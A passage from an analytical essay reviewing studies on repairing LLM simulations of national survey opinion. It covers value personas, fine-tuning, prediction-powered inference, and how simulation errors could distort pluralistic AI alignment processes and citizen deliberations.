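Switching to Chinese prompts or Chinese models does not reliably make simulated Chinese opinion more accurate. Researchers have also tried to repair simulations with real survey answers. They can put the answers into the prompt, train the model on them, or use them to correct the results afterwards. The first two methods can use old answers to other questions, but correcting the results requires new answers to the question being simulated.

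### Personas built from real people's values

The repair that needs the least data changes only the persona prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned each respondent's answers to certain World Values Survey questions into a short description of that person's values. Researchers use these questions to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression. For each of many personas, a model gave the probability of each answer to another question from the survey, and the team averaged these probabilities across personas.

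The study covered 12 models and ten populations, including those of Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Taiwan but not mainland China. For most pairs of model and country, value personas brought the average simulated answer closer to the real average than prompts with a country label or demographic traits did. The largest improvements came in countries that the models had simulated badly, such as Ghana, which greatly narrowed the gap in accuracy between those countries and Britain. Leaving nationality out of the personas made only a modest difference, so the gain does not depend mainly on what a model associates with the word "Ghana".

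The simulated answers still varied too little. One remedy is to raise each probability $\hat p_k$ to the power $1/T$, with $T$ above 1, which evens the probabilities out. But this usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

$$q_k \propto \hat p_k^{\,1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the position of option $k$ on the scale, and they choose $\beta$ to keep the average answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives the four answers about job losses, from "very worried" to "not at all worried", probabilities of 2%, 90%, 7% and 1%. The average is 2.07. With $T = 3$, evening out alone changes the probabilities to about 15%, 52%, 22% and 12%, which raises the average to 2.31. Adding the second factor changes them to about 22%, 55%, 17% and 6%, which returns the average to 2.07.

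In the tests, this brought the spread of answers much closer to the human one. It does not change the average, so it cannot correct an average that is wrong.

The method also requires a survey of the target country's values. China has one, since about 3,000 people there answered the World Values Survey. However, the test questions were about well-being, religion, ethics and politics, which are close to what the two scales measure. It is unknown how well a person's views on religion and authority predict their fear of losing a job to AI. Abels and colleagues also compared value personas only with other prompts, so the personas might be no more accurate than a simple baseline such as the average of neighbouring countries.

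### From some answers to others

A researcher can also give the model a respondent's actual answers, as Ma did with views of facial recognition. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a telephone survey from Taiwan's 2024 election. They gave three models five demographic traits and 28 answers for each person, then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. Despite the title, all the questions come from one survey, so the study tests transfer between questions rather than between surveys.

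The best model, Qwen3.5, predicted 52% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method, reached 58% after training on about 960 other respondents. The language model therefore improved on the most common answer by about half as much as the random forest did. Ku and colleagues point out that the language model achieved roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy, but always choosing the most common answer achieves about 80% of it.

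The language models did as well as the random forest on which party would best improve welfare. They did worst on where Taiwan should stand between independence and unification with China, averaging 23% correct against the random forest's 56%. That question has no close parallel in Western politics, and answers from other Taiwanese helped most on it. Ku and colleagues considered whether safety training makes models hedge on this subject, but removing that training helped one model and hurt another.

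The prompts also included response distributions for the population. No such distribution exists for a question that nobody has asked in China, such as one about extinction.

### Training on whole countries' answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven open models on World Values Survey results. Each example named a country and a question, and the model had to reproduce the country's response distribution $p$. The training reduced the quantity

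$$L = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}$$

which is 0 when the simulated distribution $\hat p$ is exactly right. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, so the training discourages a model from leaving out minorities.

The training data covered 150 questions and 46 countries, China among them. Cao and colleagues held back all eight African countries in the survey and a block of questions on other topics. To find out how much the models had learned about particular countries, they also ran the prompts with a randomly chosen country in place of the right one. These are the results for one Llama 3 model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

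| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country in prompt | Fine-tuned, right country in prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar questions, unseen African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, unseen African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal, mostly by teaching the model how people around the world answer each question rather than how individual countries do. On familiar questions in Africa, about three quarters of the gain remained when the prompt named a random country. A researcher could also learn the worldwide pattern by averaging the other countries' results. Naming the right country improved the results by 0.055, while shuffling the order of the answer options worsened them by slightly more, 0.061.

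The model did worse on new questions, where giving it the right country improved its score by only 0.02 to 0.03. It did about as well in Africa as in countries it had trained on, but this is weak evidence that it can simulate new countries, because the country made so little difference in either group.

Cao and colleagues also tried questions from a different survey, by Pew Research Center, in ten of the training countries. The same model's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767, so the training carries over to new surveys to some extent, but the model still identified a country's most popular answer only 56% of the time. Another version, trained and tested on the Chinese translation of the World Values Survey, scored about the same as the English one.

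### Training can make cultures look more alike

Training on survey data may also blur the differences between publics that a simulation is supposed to show. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used World Values Survey answers to train a separate version of a model for each of ten cultures, including Chinese, Arab and Korean. Each version then classified texts from every culture as offensive or not. If training preserves cultural differences, the Korean version should classify Korean texts more accurately than the other versions do.

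Let $M_{ji}$ be the score of version $j$ on texts from culture $i$. For $n$ cultures, the measure of distinctiveness is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

which is 1 if every version is the best judge of its own culture. Llama scored 0.76, Gemma 0.81 and Qwen 0.92. Adding examples of everyday social norms to the training data raised the scores to 0.89, 0.83 and 0.94. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought them down to 0.76, 0.73 and 0.86, so more cultural material is not always better.

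This is indirect evidence about simulated surveys, because judging offensive text is a different task. A version may also do well on another culture's texts only because it follows instructions better. Unusable replies from the Llama model fell from 21% to 11% after the training.

Cao and colleagues measured how much survey answers differed between countries. Fine-tuning slightly increased the differences in one Llama model and reduced them in another. In every model they tested, with or without fine-tuning, answers differed less between countries than they do in reality.

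### Gains for rural and older people

The largest of these training efforts is *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers a survey from the first interviews to the final questionnaire. The researchers first trained three small open models on 44,000 interview dialogues and more than 400,000 survey records from the United States, Europe and China. They then trained the models on four tasks: inferring who an interviewee is, continuing an interview, predicting attitudes and filling in a questionnaire.

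On a Chinese household survey, the Qwen version predicted 67% of answers correctly, up from 52% before the training. GPT-4o, given a few examples, predicted 54% correctly. On the American General Social Survey, the Qwen version rose from 25% to 52%.

Lin and colleagues also report especially large gains for people in rural areas, people aged 76 and over, the self-employed, and those with low or middle incomes. These gains are in predicting attitudes expressed in 161 interviews conducted by the team's own experts, not answers to either national survey. The interviews are very probably Chinese, since the team is based in Zhejiang and its members ran a closely related study of how people see "common prosperity", the Chinese government's programme to narrow the wealth gap. That study, Jiang and Lin's *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs*, also reports that training helped most for groups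 such as people with low incomes or little education. But few of the 161 interviewees can have been over 75, so the result for the oldest group is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues also left out each stage of the training in turn. Without the interviews and the 400,000 survey records, the Llama version's accuracy on the team's own questionnaire fell only from 56% to 55%. Without the training on the tasks themselves, which included answers to that questionnaire, it fell to 34%. So a large amount of Chinese data on other subjects helped little without data from the target survey.

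A researcher who has survey data may not need a language model. In the study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, ordinary statistical models trained on real answers predicted individual Europeans' attitudes to AI better than any of the four language models tested. Lin and colleagues did not compare their models with a lookup table or a regression.

### Correcting the total with a few hundred interviews

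A researcher can measure the model's error and subtract it from the simulated estimate instead of improving the model. Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. It requires real answers from a random sample of people, plus simulated answers for those same people and many others.

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated respondents agree with a statement about AI. The researcher also interviews 200 real people, and 80% of them agree, compared with 62% of their simulated counterparts. The model is 18 points too low for these people, so the corrected estimate is 60 + 18 = 78%.

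In general, let $\bar y_n$ be the average of the $n$ real answers, $\bar{\hat y}_n$ the simulated average for the same people, and $\bar{\hat y}_N$ the simulated average for the $N$ others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_N - \bar{\hat y}_n\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the simulation. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives 80 + (60 − 62) = 78, the same result as before. The estimate starts from the interviews, and all that the 10,000 simulated answers contribute is an adjustment of 2 points. The model could be wrong by 18 points or by 50 without biasing the result, because the same error is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

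Removing bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, however. If real and simulated answers have a correlation of only 0.2, as with Peng's digital twins, giving the simulation full weight makes the estimate less precise. The 78% then has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 5.5 points for the 200 interviews alone.

A smaller weight avoids this. The best one is

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_{\hat y}}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

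where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers, and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ are their standard deviations. In the example it is about 0.16, which gives an estimate of 79.7%, almost the same as the interviews. The number of interviews that would be equally precise without any simulation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight cuts the variance by about 4%, which makes a survey of 200 people about as precise as one of 208. At 0.28, the stronger of the two correlations that Suchecki and Florès found for Europeans, it would be about as precise as a survey of 217. Matching a survey of 400 would take a correlation of about 0.71. Generating a million simulated answers instead of 10,000 would hardly help, because the correlation limits the gain.

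Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced this weighting in *PPI++* (2023) and proved that, with enough data, it is never less precise than the human answers alone. When there are few human answers, estimating the best weight from those same answers adds error, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses. As a rough rule, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people surveyed. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.2 for 25.

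### What the correction achieved in real surveys

Tests on American data gave results similar to the worked example. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, simulated answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, then corrected them with answers from 100 people. Before correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. With the best weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. But adding the simulated answers improved precision only as much as 1% to 7% more interviews would have on average, and at most 14%. At full weight, the estimates were less precise than the interviews alone.

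The simulation contributes less to the fall in error than it seems to, because 100 randomly chosen people would give an unbiased estimate without it. Correcting the total also leaves the individual simulated answers as wrong as they were, and it can increase the error for some groups. In the diet survey, a correction based on the whole sample reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

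Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting its results. The error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. They describe a related method, the mixed-subjects design of Broska, Howes and van Loon, in which researchers treat a model's predictions as observations alongside those from human participants.

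A Korean test had similar results. Choi and colleagues used answers from 74 people to correct simulated beliefs about COVID-19. Real Koreans rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. When the model rated all the claims together, its average was 1.77, and the correction raised this to 2.12. When it rated one claim at a time, its average was already nearly right at 2.01, but the correction raised that to 2.12 too. After correction, all four prompting methods gave 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because that was close to the average of the 74 people.

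Fine-tuning a model on responses from the same 74 people gave more useful results. The best version came closest to the real distribution and reproduced the links between people's traits and beliefs well, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect. Among conservatives the score was only 0.40, though the subgroup was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. Fine-tuning on a pilot survey may therefore correct the national results but still simulate a minority badly.

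*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum number of interviews, because the number needed depends on factors such as the response rate, how much opinion varies and which subgroup the researcher wants to study. The people interviewed must also be representative of the public. If the 200 people come from an online panel with too many AI users, the correction will move the estimate towards those users' opinions.

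### The least surveyed publics gain least

All these repairs work best where good surveys already exist. Value personas require a survey of the country's values, and fine-tuning works best with answers to the same questions. A correction requires a sound sample of the population, and a researcher who has one gains little from the simulation.

The large gains in Ghana are consistent with this. Models simulate Ghana badly, but the World Values Survey has covered it, so survey data can make up for the shortage of training text. A country with neither good surveys nor much text would not benefit. China is well surveyed on values and general attitudes to AI, so survey data could repair a simulation of Chinese optimism, although the existing surveys already measure it. A simulation would be most useful on extinction and loss of control, but researchers have no national survey answers on those topics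 to train on or correct with.

A defender can reply that a model trained on surveys from similar countries, such as Kenya and Ghana, might simulate Uganda well even if nobody had surveyed Uganda. Wang's results support part of this reply, since the average of a European country's neighbours was a much better estimate than the simulation, although that average did not involve a language model.

The results from Cao and colleagues give a rough check on whether neighbours help a fine-tuned model. Besides the African countries, they held back 11 countries with medium GDP, such as Malaysia, Peru and Greece. Most of these have neighbours in the training data, whereas the African countries have none from their own continent. If neighbours helped, fine-tuning should have improved the medium-GDP group more. On familiar questions, the average gain across the seven models was nearly the same, at 0.133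 for that group and 0.130 for Africa. This is only weak evidence that neighbours don't help, because the two groups differ in other ways and share Nigeria and Morocco. A better test would train one model with a country's neighbours and another without them, then compare their errors for that country.

Neighbouring countries may also be poor substitutes for each other on opinions about AI. People in Japan are much more worried and much less excited about AI than people in China, so a model that used Japanese answers in place of missing Chinese ones would portray the Chinese public as far more pessimistic than it is.

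## What the errors do when AI is aligned to many publics' values

AI companies and nonprofits already ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and some projects use language models to predict or supplement the answers. Errors in these simulated answers can change which rules an AI system follows.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want from a pluralistic model. The question of whether employers should use AI to monitor their staff can illustrate the differences.

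- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone chooses, such as that of a trade unionist or a Nigerian.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of Nigerians say no, the model says no 70% of the time.

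A distributionally pluralistic model is, by definition, an accurate simulation of a public. Steering requires an accurate simulation only when the perspective belongs to a real group, such as Nigerians. A utilitarian's answer, for example, doesn't depend on how many utilitarians there are. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering towards a broadly defined group can hide the differences within it.

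Overton pluralism requires the least knowledge of public opinion, since the model has to know which views exist but not how common they are. But someone must decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one way is to poll people and keep the answers that reach a minimum level of support. If a developer ran that poll on simulated respondents, flattening could remove a view that one person in ten holds, and the model would never present it.

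A developer must also decide whose opinions to match, which even a perfect simulation would not settle. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and argue that a claim of pluralism means little without a named population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists all users, a local community, experts and marginalized groups as possible choices, and points out that inequality shapes the opinions a survey records.

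Some designs build the simulated public into the AI system. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes one in which separate language models stand for different communities and another model combines their answers according to each community's share of the population. Jo points out that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Jo instead trained a small Llama model on real American survey results. On new questions from the same surveys, its average distance from the real answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were to the training topics.

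### Where simulated opinion already plays a part

The best-documented case is a process described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Konya, Schirch and colleagues ran it three times with the American public as part of an OpenAI programme. Each run produced rules for how AI assistants should handle one subject: medical advice, vaccines, or wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

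First, 250 to 300 people learned about the subject, wrote their views and voted on each other's. Software then searched for views with support across age, gender, religion, race and party. GPT-4 turned these views into 30 to 40 draft rules, and the organisers kept 7 to 15. Experts revised the rules, and a second group commented on them. Finally, about 1,000 people voted, and between 75% and 81% supported each set of rules.

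This process uses simulation in two places. One is the online platform, Remesh, which lets moderators rehearse with a simulated dialogue before the real one. A bad rehearsal might leave them with a badly worded question, but real people would still answer it.

The second use has more influence on the result. Nobody can vote on hundreds of statements, so a language model combined with a statistical model predicts the votes that participants did not cast. Each run collected nearly 100,000 votes on about 5,000 statements, or roughly 20 votes per statement, in dialogues of at least 250 people. Most of the votes used to rank the statements were therefore predictions. Real people vote at the end, so a wrong prediction is unlikely to get an unpopular rule adopted, but it can eliminate a popular idea before the public sees it.

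Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict Brazilians' choices on proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of the participants' choices predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate. Adding the predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted. This was an experiment, and no government acted on the predictions. A thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), extends the idea to digital twins that would represent citizens.

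*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) also used simulated people to represent absent ones, at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. A language model listened to the discussion, invented characters whom the decisions would affect, and raised objections on their behalf. Several of these characters owned small local businesses, and the students ended up recommending questions for an expert panel about the cost to such businesses.

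In alignment research, simulated people sometimes also supply the ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset in which 1,500 simulated users give feedback on a model's answers. This becomes circular if developers use such feedback to score how representative a model is. If the simulated users underestimate a public's support for something by 20 points, a model that makes the same error gets a perfect score, and an accurate model appears to be 20 points off. The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework avoids this by scoring models against real people's answers.

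The larger projects by AI developers and nonprofits still count real people's opinions:

- For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered principles from the public on an online platform and trained a model to follow them.
- For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank possible chatbot answers. The questions were machine-written, but the rankings were human.
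- In 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used the differences to propose changes.
- The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used results from its Global Dialogues.

None of these projects lets simulated people decide the outcome on behalf of a country.

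### One wrong country can change the result

Konya's process produced rules on medical advice, including one that tells AI assistants not to offer a diagnosis in reply to general medical questions. In the final vote, 63% of Americans supported that rule. People in countries with few doctors might prefer an assistant that does offer a diagnosis.

Suppose three publics vote on a rule that lets AI assistants offer a diagnosis, and each public counts equally. Their true support is 40%, 45% and 80% (the numbers are invented), so the average is 55% and the rule passes. If a model simulates the third public's support as 60%, the average falls to 48% and the rule fails.

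| Source of the opinions | First public | Second public | Third public | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's true opinion | 40% | 45% | 80% | 55% |
| Simulation that is wrong about the third public | 40% | 45% | 60% | 48% |
| Simulation in which everyone gives their public's most common answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Real people from the first two publics only | 40% | 45% | – | 42.5% |

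In general, if public $c$ has weight $w_c$ and the simulation is off by $e_c$, the average is off by

$$\sum_c w_c\,e_c$$

In the second row this is a third of −20, or about −7 points, which outweighs the rule's 5-point lead. Underestimating the third public by more than 15 points would reverse the result. Errors of that size are realistic, since Kim and Cho's simulations of Koreans were off by 14 to 17 points on average. If publics were weighted by population, errors about China and India would matter most.

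The compression seen in simulations of life satisfaction would produce almost the same error. If a model started from a standard answer of 40% and moved halfway towards each public's true opinion, it would put the three publics at 40%, 42.5% and 60%.

The error favours people who agree with the standard answer, wherever they live. In the example, these are most people in the first two publics and the one in five people in the third public who oppose the rule. In the GlobalOpinionQA tests, a model's default answers were mostly closest to Western opinion, so Western majorities would often benefit. They would not always benefit, since GPT-4o was more accurate about China on some subjects.

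The effect of an error also depends on how the developer combines the publics. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of formulas for combining individual people's ratings, which can also combine countries. If $s_c$ is support in public $c$ and there are $n$ publics, the combined score is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} s_c^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

for any $\alpha$ of 0 or more except 1, which has its own formula. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the support of the least favourable public, which protects groups that a majority could outvote.

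Konya's team ranked statements in this protective way, by their lowest support in any demographic group. In the example, the lowest support is 40% whether the simulation gives the third public 80% or 60%, so the error doesn't affect the ranking. But suppose all three publics support another rule at 70%, and the simulation puts one of them at 50%. That error lowers the average by only 7 points but the lowest support by 20. A method that protects minorities therefore depends heavily on the simulation being accurate for each of them.

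### How flattening hides a minority

The third row of the table shows the most extreme flattening, where every simulated respondent gives the most common answer for their kind of person. If supporters of the rule are a minority among every kind of person in the first two publics, the simulation includes no supporters there, and likewise no opponents in the third. Average support falls from 55% to 33%, although the simulation gets the majority view right in all three publics.

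Real simulations sometimes come close to this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had 640 simulated Koreans choose between pairs of policies from two national surveys. Asked how best to help parents balance work and family, 100% chose flexible working over higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real Koreans. Across all eight questions, simulated support within demographic groups was off by an average of 29 points, even though the model was OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Sol. When real groups disagreed about which policy was better, the simulation correctly showed which group was more in favour in 49 of 110 comparisons and got it wrong in 51.

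A model can score well overall and still miss a minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70/20/10 between three answers, while the model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out the answer of one person in ten. In another example, two equally large groups support a proposal at 80% and 20%, and the model swaps the figures. Overall support is 50% either way, so a check of the national figure would find no error.

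Simulated answers about AI risk might leave out the minority in an optimistic country who fear losing their jobs. A developer who saw only those answers would have no reason to write a rule that protects this minority.

### Simulated citizens reversed a real Korean decision

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days considering whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. Before the panel received any information, 57% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction. By the end, 59% did, and the panel recommended resuming.

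Jang and colleagues reran the process with six current models. For each model, they created 498 simulated participants from real respondents' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. With every model, a majority ended up wanting to stop construction. Support for resuming ranged from 31% to 49%.

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming. But when they role-played the citizens, they reached the opposite conclusion.

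The debates had little effect on the outcome. When simulated participants spoke without seeing anyone else's arguments, final support for resuming was within 9 points of the result after a debate. Moderators may learn from this kind of rehearsal which arguments will come up, but they will learn little about which ones will persuade people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation is different in kind from real deliberation, rather than an inaccurate copy of it, because language models lack the differences in perspective that make deliberation valuable.

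The Korean result shows that simulated citizens can reach the opposite of a real decision made outside the West. It doesn't show a bias towards the West, because Jang and colleagues did not compare the simulated panel with Western opinion on the reactors. They also simulated a policy debate, not the training of an AI system.

Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI system serves a country's people worse when it is aligned using poor simulations of their opinions, but researchers have measured parts of this process. Simulations are often wrong about countries, as earlier sections described. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that a trained model's behaviour depends on who rates its answers and how the developer combines the ratings. Those raters were real people, so the effect of simulated raters is still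 an inference.

Researchers could test whether bias in simulated ratings passes into the finished system by training two copies of a model, one on ratings from people in several countries and the other on simulated ratings for the same kinds of people. New participants in each country would then compare the two copies without knowing which was which. If the copy trained on simulated ratings did worse against the other copy in Nigeria than in the United States, the bias would have carried over.

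### Human raters leave countries out too

The usual alternative to simulation is a pool of human raters, but these pools are also biased. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a pool that overrepresents some groups can bias preference training. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a 2023 exercise to which OpenAI agreed to respond, all 1,000 people who ranked their priorities for making AI safe were American.

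International datasets are better but still have large gaps. PRISM, which Wu and Bodhwani cite as a source that links people's ratings to their backgrounds, has 1,500 participants living in 38 countries, an average of about 40 per country. More than 150 countries have no residents in the dataset. OpenAI's dataset covers 19 countries, with about 50 participants each.

Participant pools can also be unrepresentative within a country. Konya's team balanced its samples against the American census, but only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. Participants were also more excited about AI than Americans in general, which is a serious flaw in a process for writing rules about AI.

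The answers raters choose from can add a further bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites decades of polling research showing that the options offered can strongly affect what people seem to prefer. If all four of a chatbot's possible answers reflect the same values, even a perfectly representative pool of raters can't express a preference for different values.

In the three-publics example, leaving out the third public causes a larger error than simulating it badly. True support for the rule is 55%. The faulty simulation gives 48%, while using real people from only the first two publics gives 42.5%.

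The comparison changes if the pool includes even a modest number of people from the third public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters live there and the rest are split evenly between the other two. If every rater counts equally, support for the rule comes out at 46%. But a developer can give each public the same total weight, which brings the estimate back to 55%, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the raters are random samples of their publics. Weighting cannot fix the simulation, because its answers for the third public are wrong.

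Real pools are rarely random samples, and weighting does not help if the Nigerians in a pool are mostly urban graduates. Still, if a developer can recruit 100 people in a country, doing so is better than simulating the country's opinion.

### Does an accurate stand-in give people a say?

Some objections to simulated publics would remain even if every error disappeared. Under one definition, which *Habermolt* (2026) takes from earlier research, an AI agent represents someone faithfully if it leads to the same collective outcome that the person would have reached. Critics can accept that an agent meets this standard and still object that the person had no part in the decision. People who take part in a consultation can reject the question, raise something nobody expected or change their minds. Unlike simulated people, they can also complain afterwards that the organisers ignored them.

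One student in Fulay and Roy's assembly feared that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people. The assembly illustrates this danger, because the tool often invented members of the university's facilities staff, who would have to carry out the students' plans, even though real staff could have been invited.

Simulated opinion may also influence the public it is supposed to describe. Karpas (2026) interviewed Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. She worries that if leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, people's sense of reality will have something artificial at its core. An AI company could create a similar loop by training a chatbot on simulated Chinese opinion and offering it to users in China.

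Defenders of simulation can reply that nearly all consultations leave most people out. A poll of 1,000 people leaves out the millions not selected, and a citizens' assembly excludes even more. The students also said that the tool showed them perspectives they had missed, and they could ignore it. On this view, simulation widens a consultation as long as real people judge what it produces.

The reply is convincing when simulated people only add ideas. It is weaker when their answers replace votes or remove proposals, because the people affected may never find out what was lost. Claudio Novelli of Yale, whom Karpas also interviewed, similarly thinks political parties can use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, where mistakes are easy to reverse, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

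*Habermolt* proposes to keep people in control by having each person write their own input. An agent then speaks for them while they are away, and they can inspect and correct what it said. This answers much of the objection for people who sign up, but it doesn't help people whose opinions a company simulates without their knowledge, because they can't see or correct the answers.

### Two checks before anyone uses the answers

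Testing a simulation against a large survey can cost as much as doing the survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) therefore proposes two cheaper checks that an organisation could run first. The researchers tried the checks on nine models, which rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

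The first check is for logical consistency. If men rate a claim at 2 on average and women at 4, the population's average cannot be 5. For each claim there must be some share of men $q$, between 0 and 1, for which

$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

A stricter version requires the same $q$ for every claim on a topic, since the population doesn't change from one claim to the next. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed even the easier version when it required the average to lie between the two groups for 80% of claims.

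The second check compares the simulation with what experts expect, or with a small survey. For example, men and women should agree that a claim such as "A circle is round" is harmless, but differ on claims about abortion. No model got both right. Some produced a gender gap on the obvious claims, while others showed none on abortion.

Training one of the models on a small number of human ratings made it pass every test of the second kind, but also made it less consistent. Neumann and colleagues recommend that organisations reconsider or abandon a simulation that fails, and treat a pass only as a reason to test further.

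The checks covered gender, but they would be easy to adapt to nationality. A researcher could ask a model for opinion in China, Nigeria and the United States, then for the three countries combined, and see whether the combined figure was possible given the three separate ones.

The consistency check would not catch the error in the three-publics example, because simulated support of 40%, 45% and 60%, with an average of 48%, is consistent. The second check could catch it, but only if someone had reason to expect much higher support in the third public or asked people there. A random sample of 50 people would be enough, because its result would probably fall within about 11 points of the true 80%, well above the simulated 60%.
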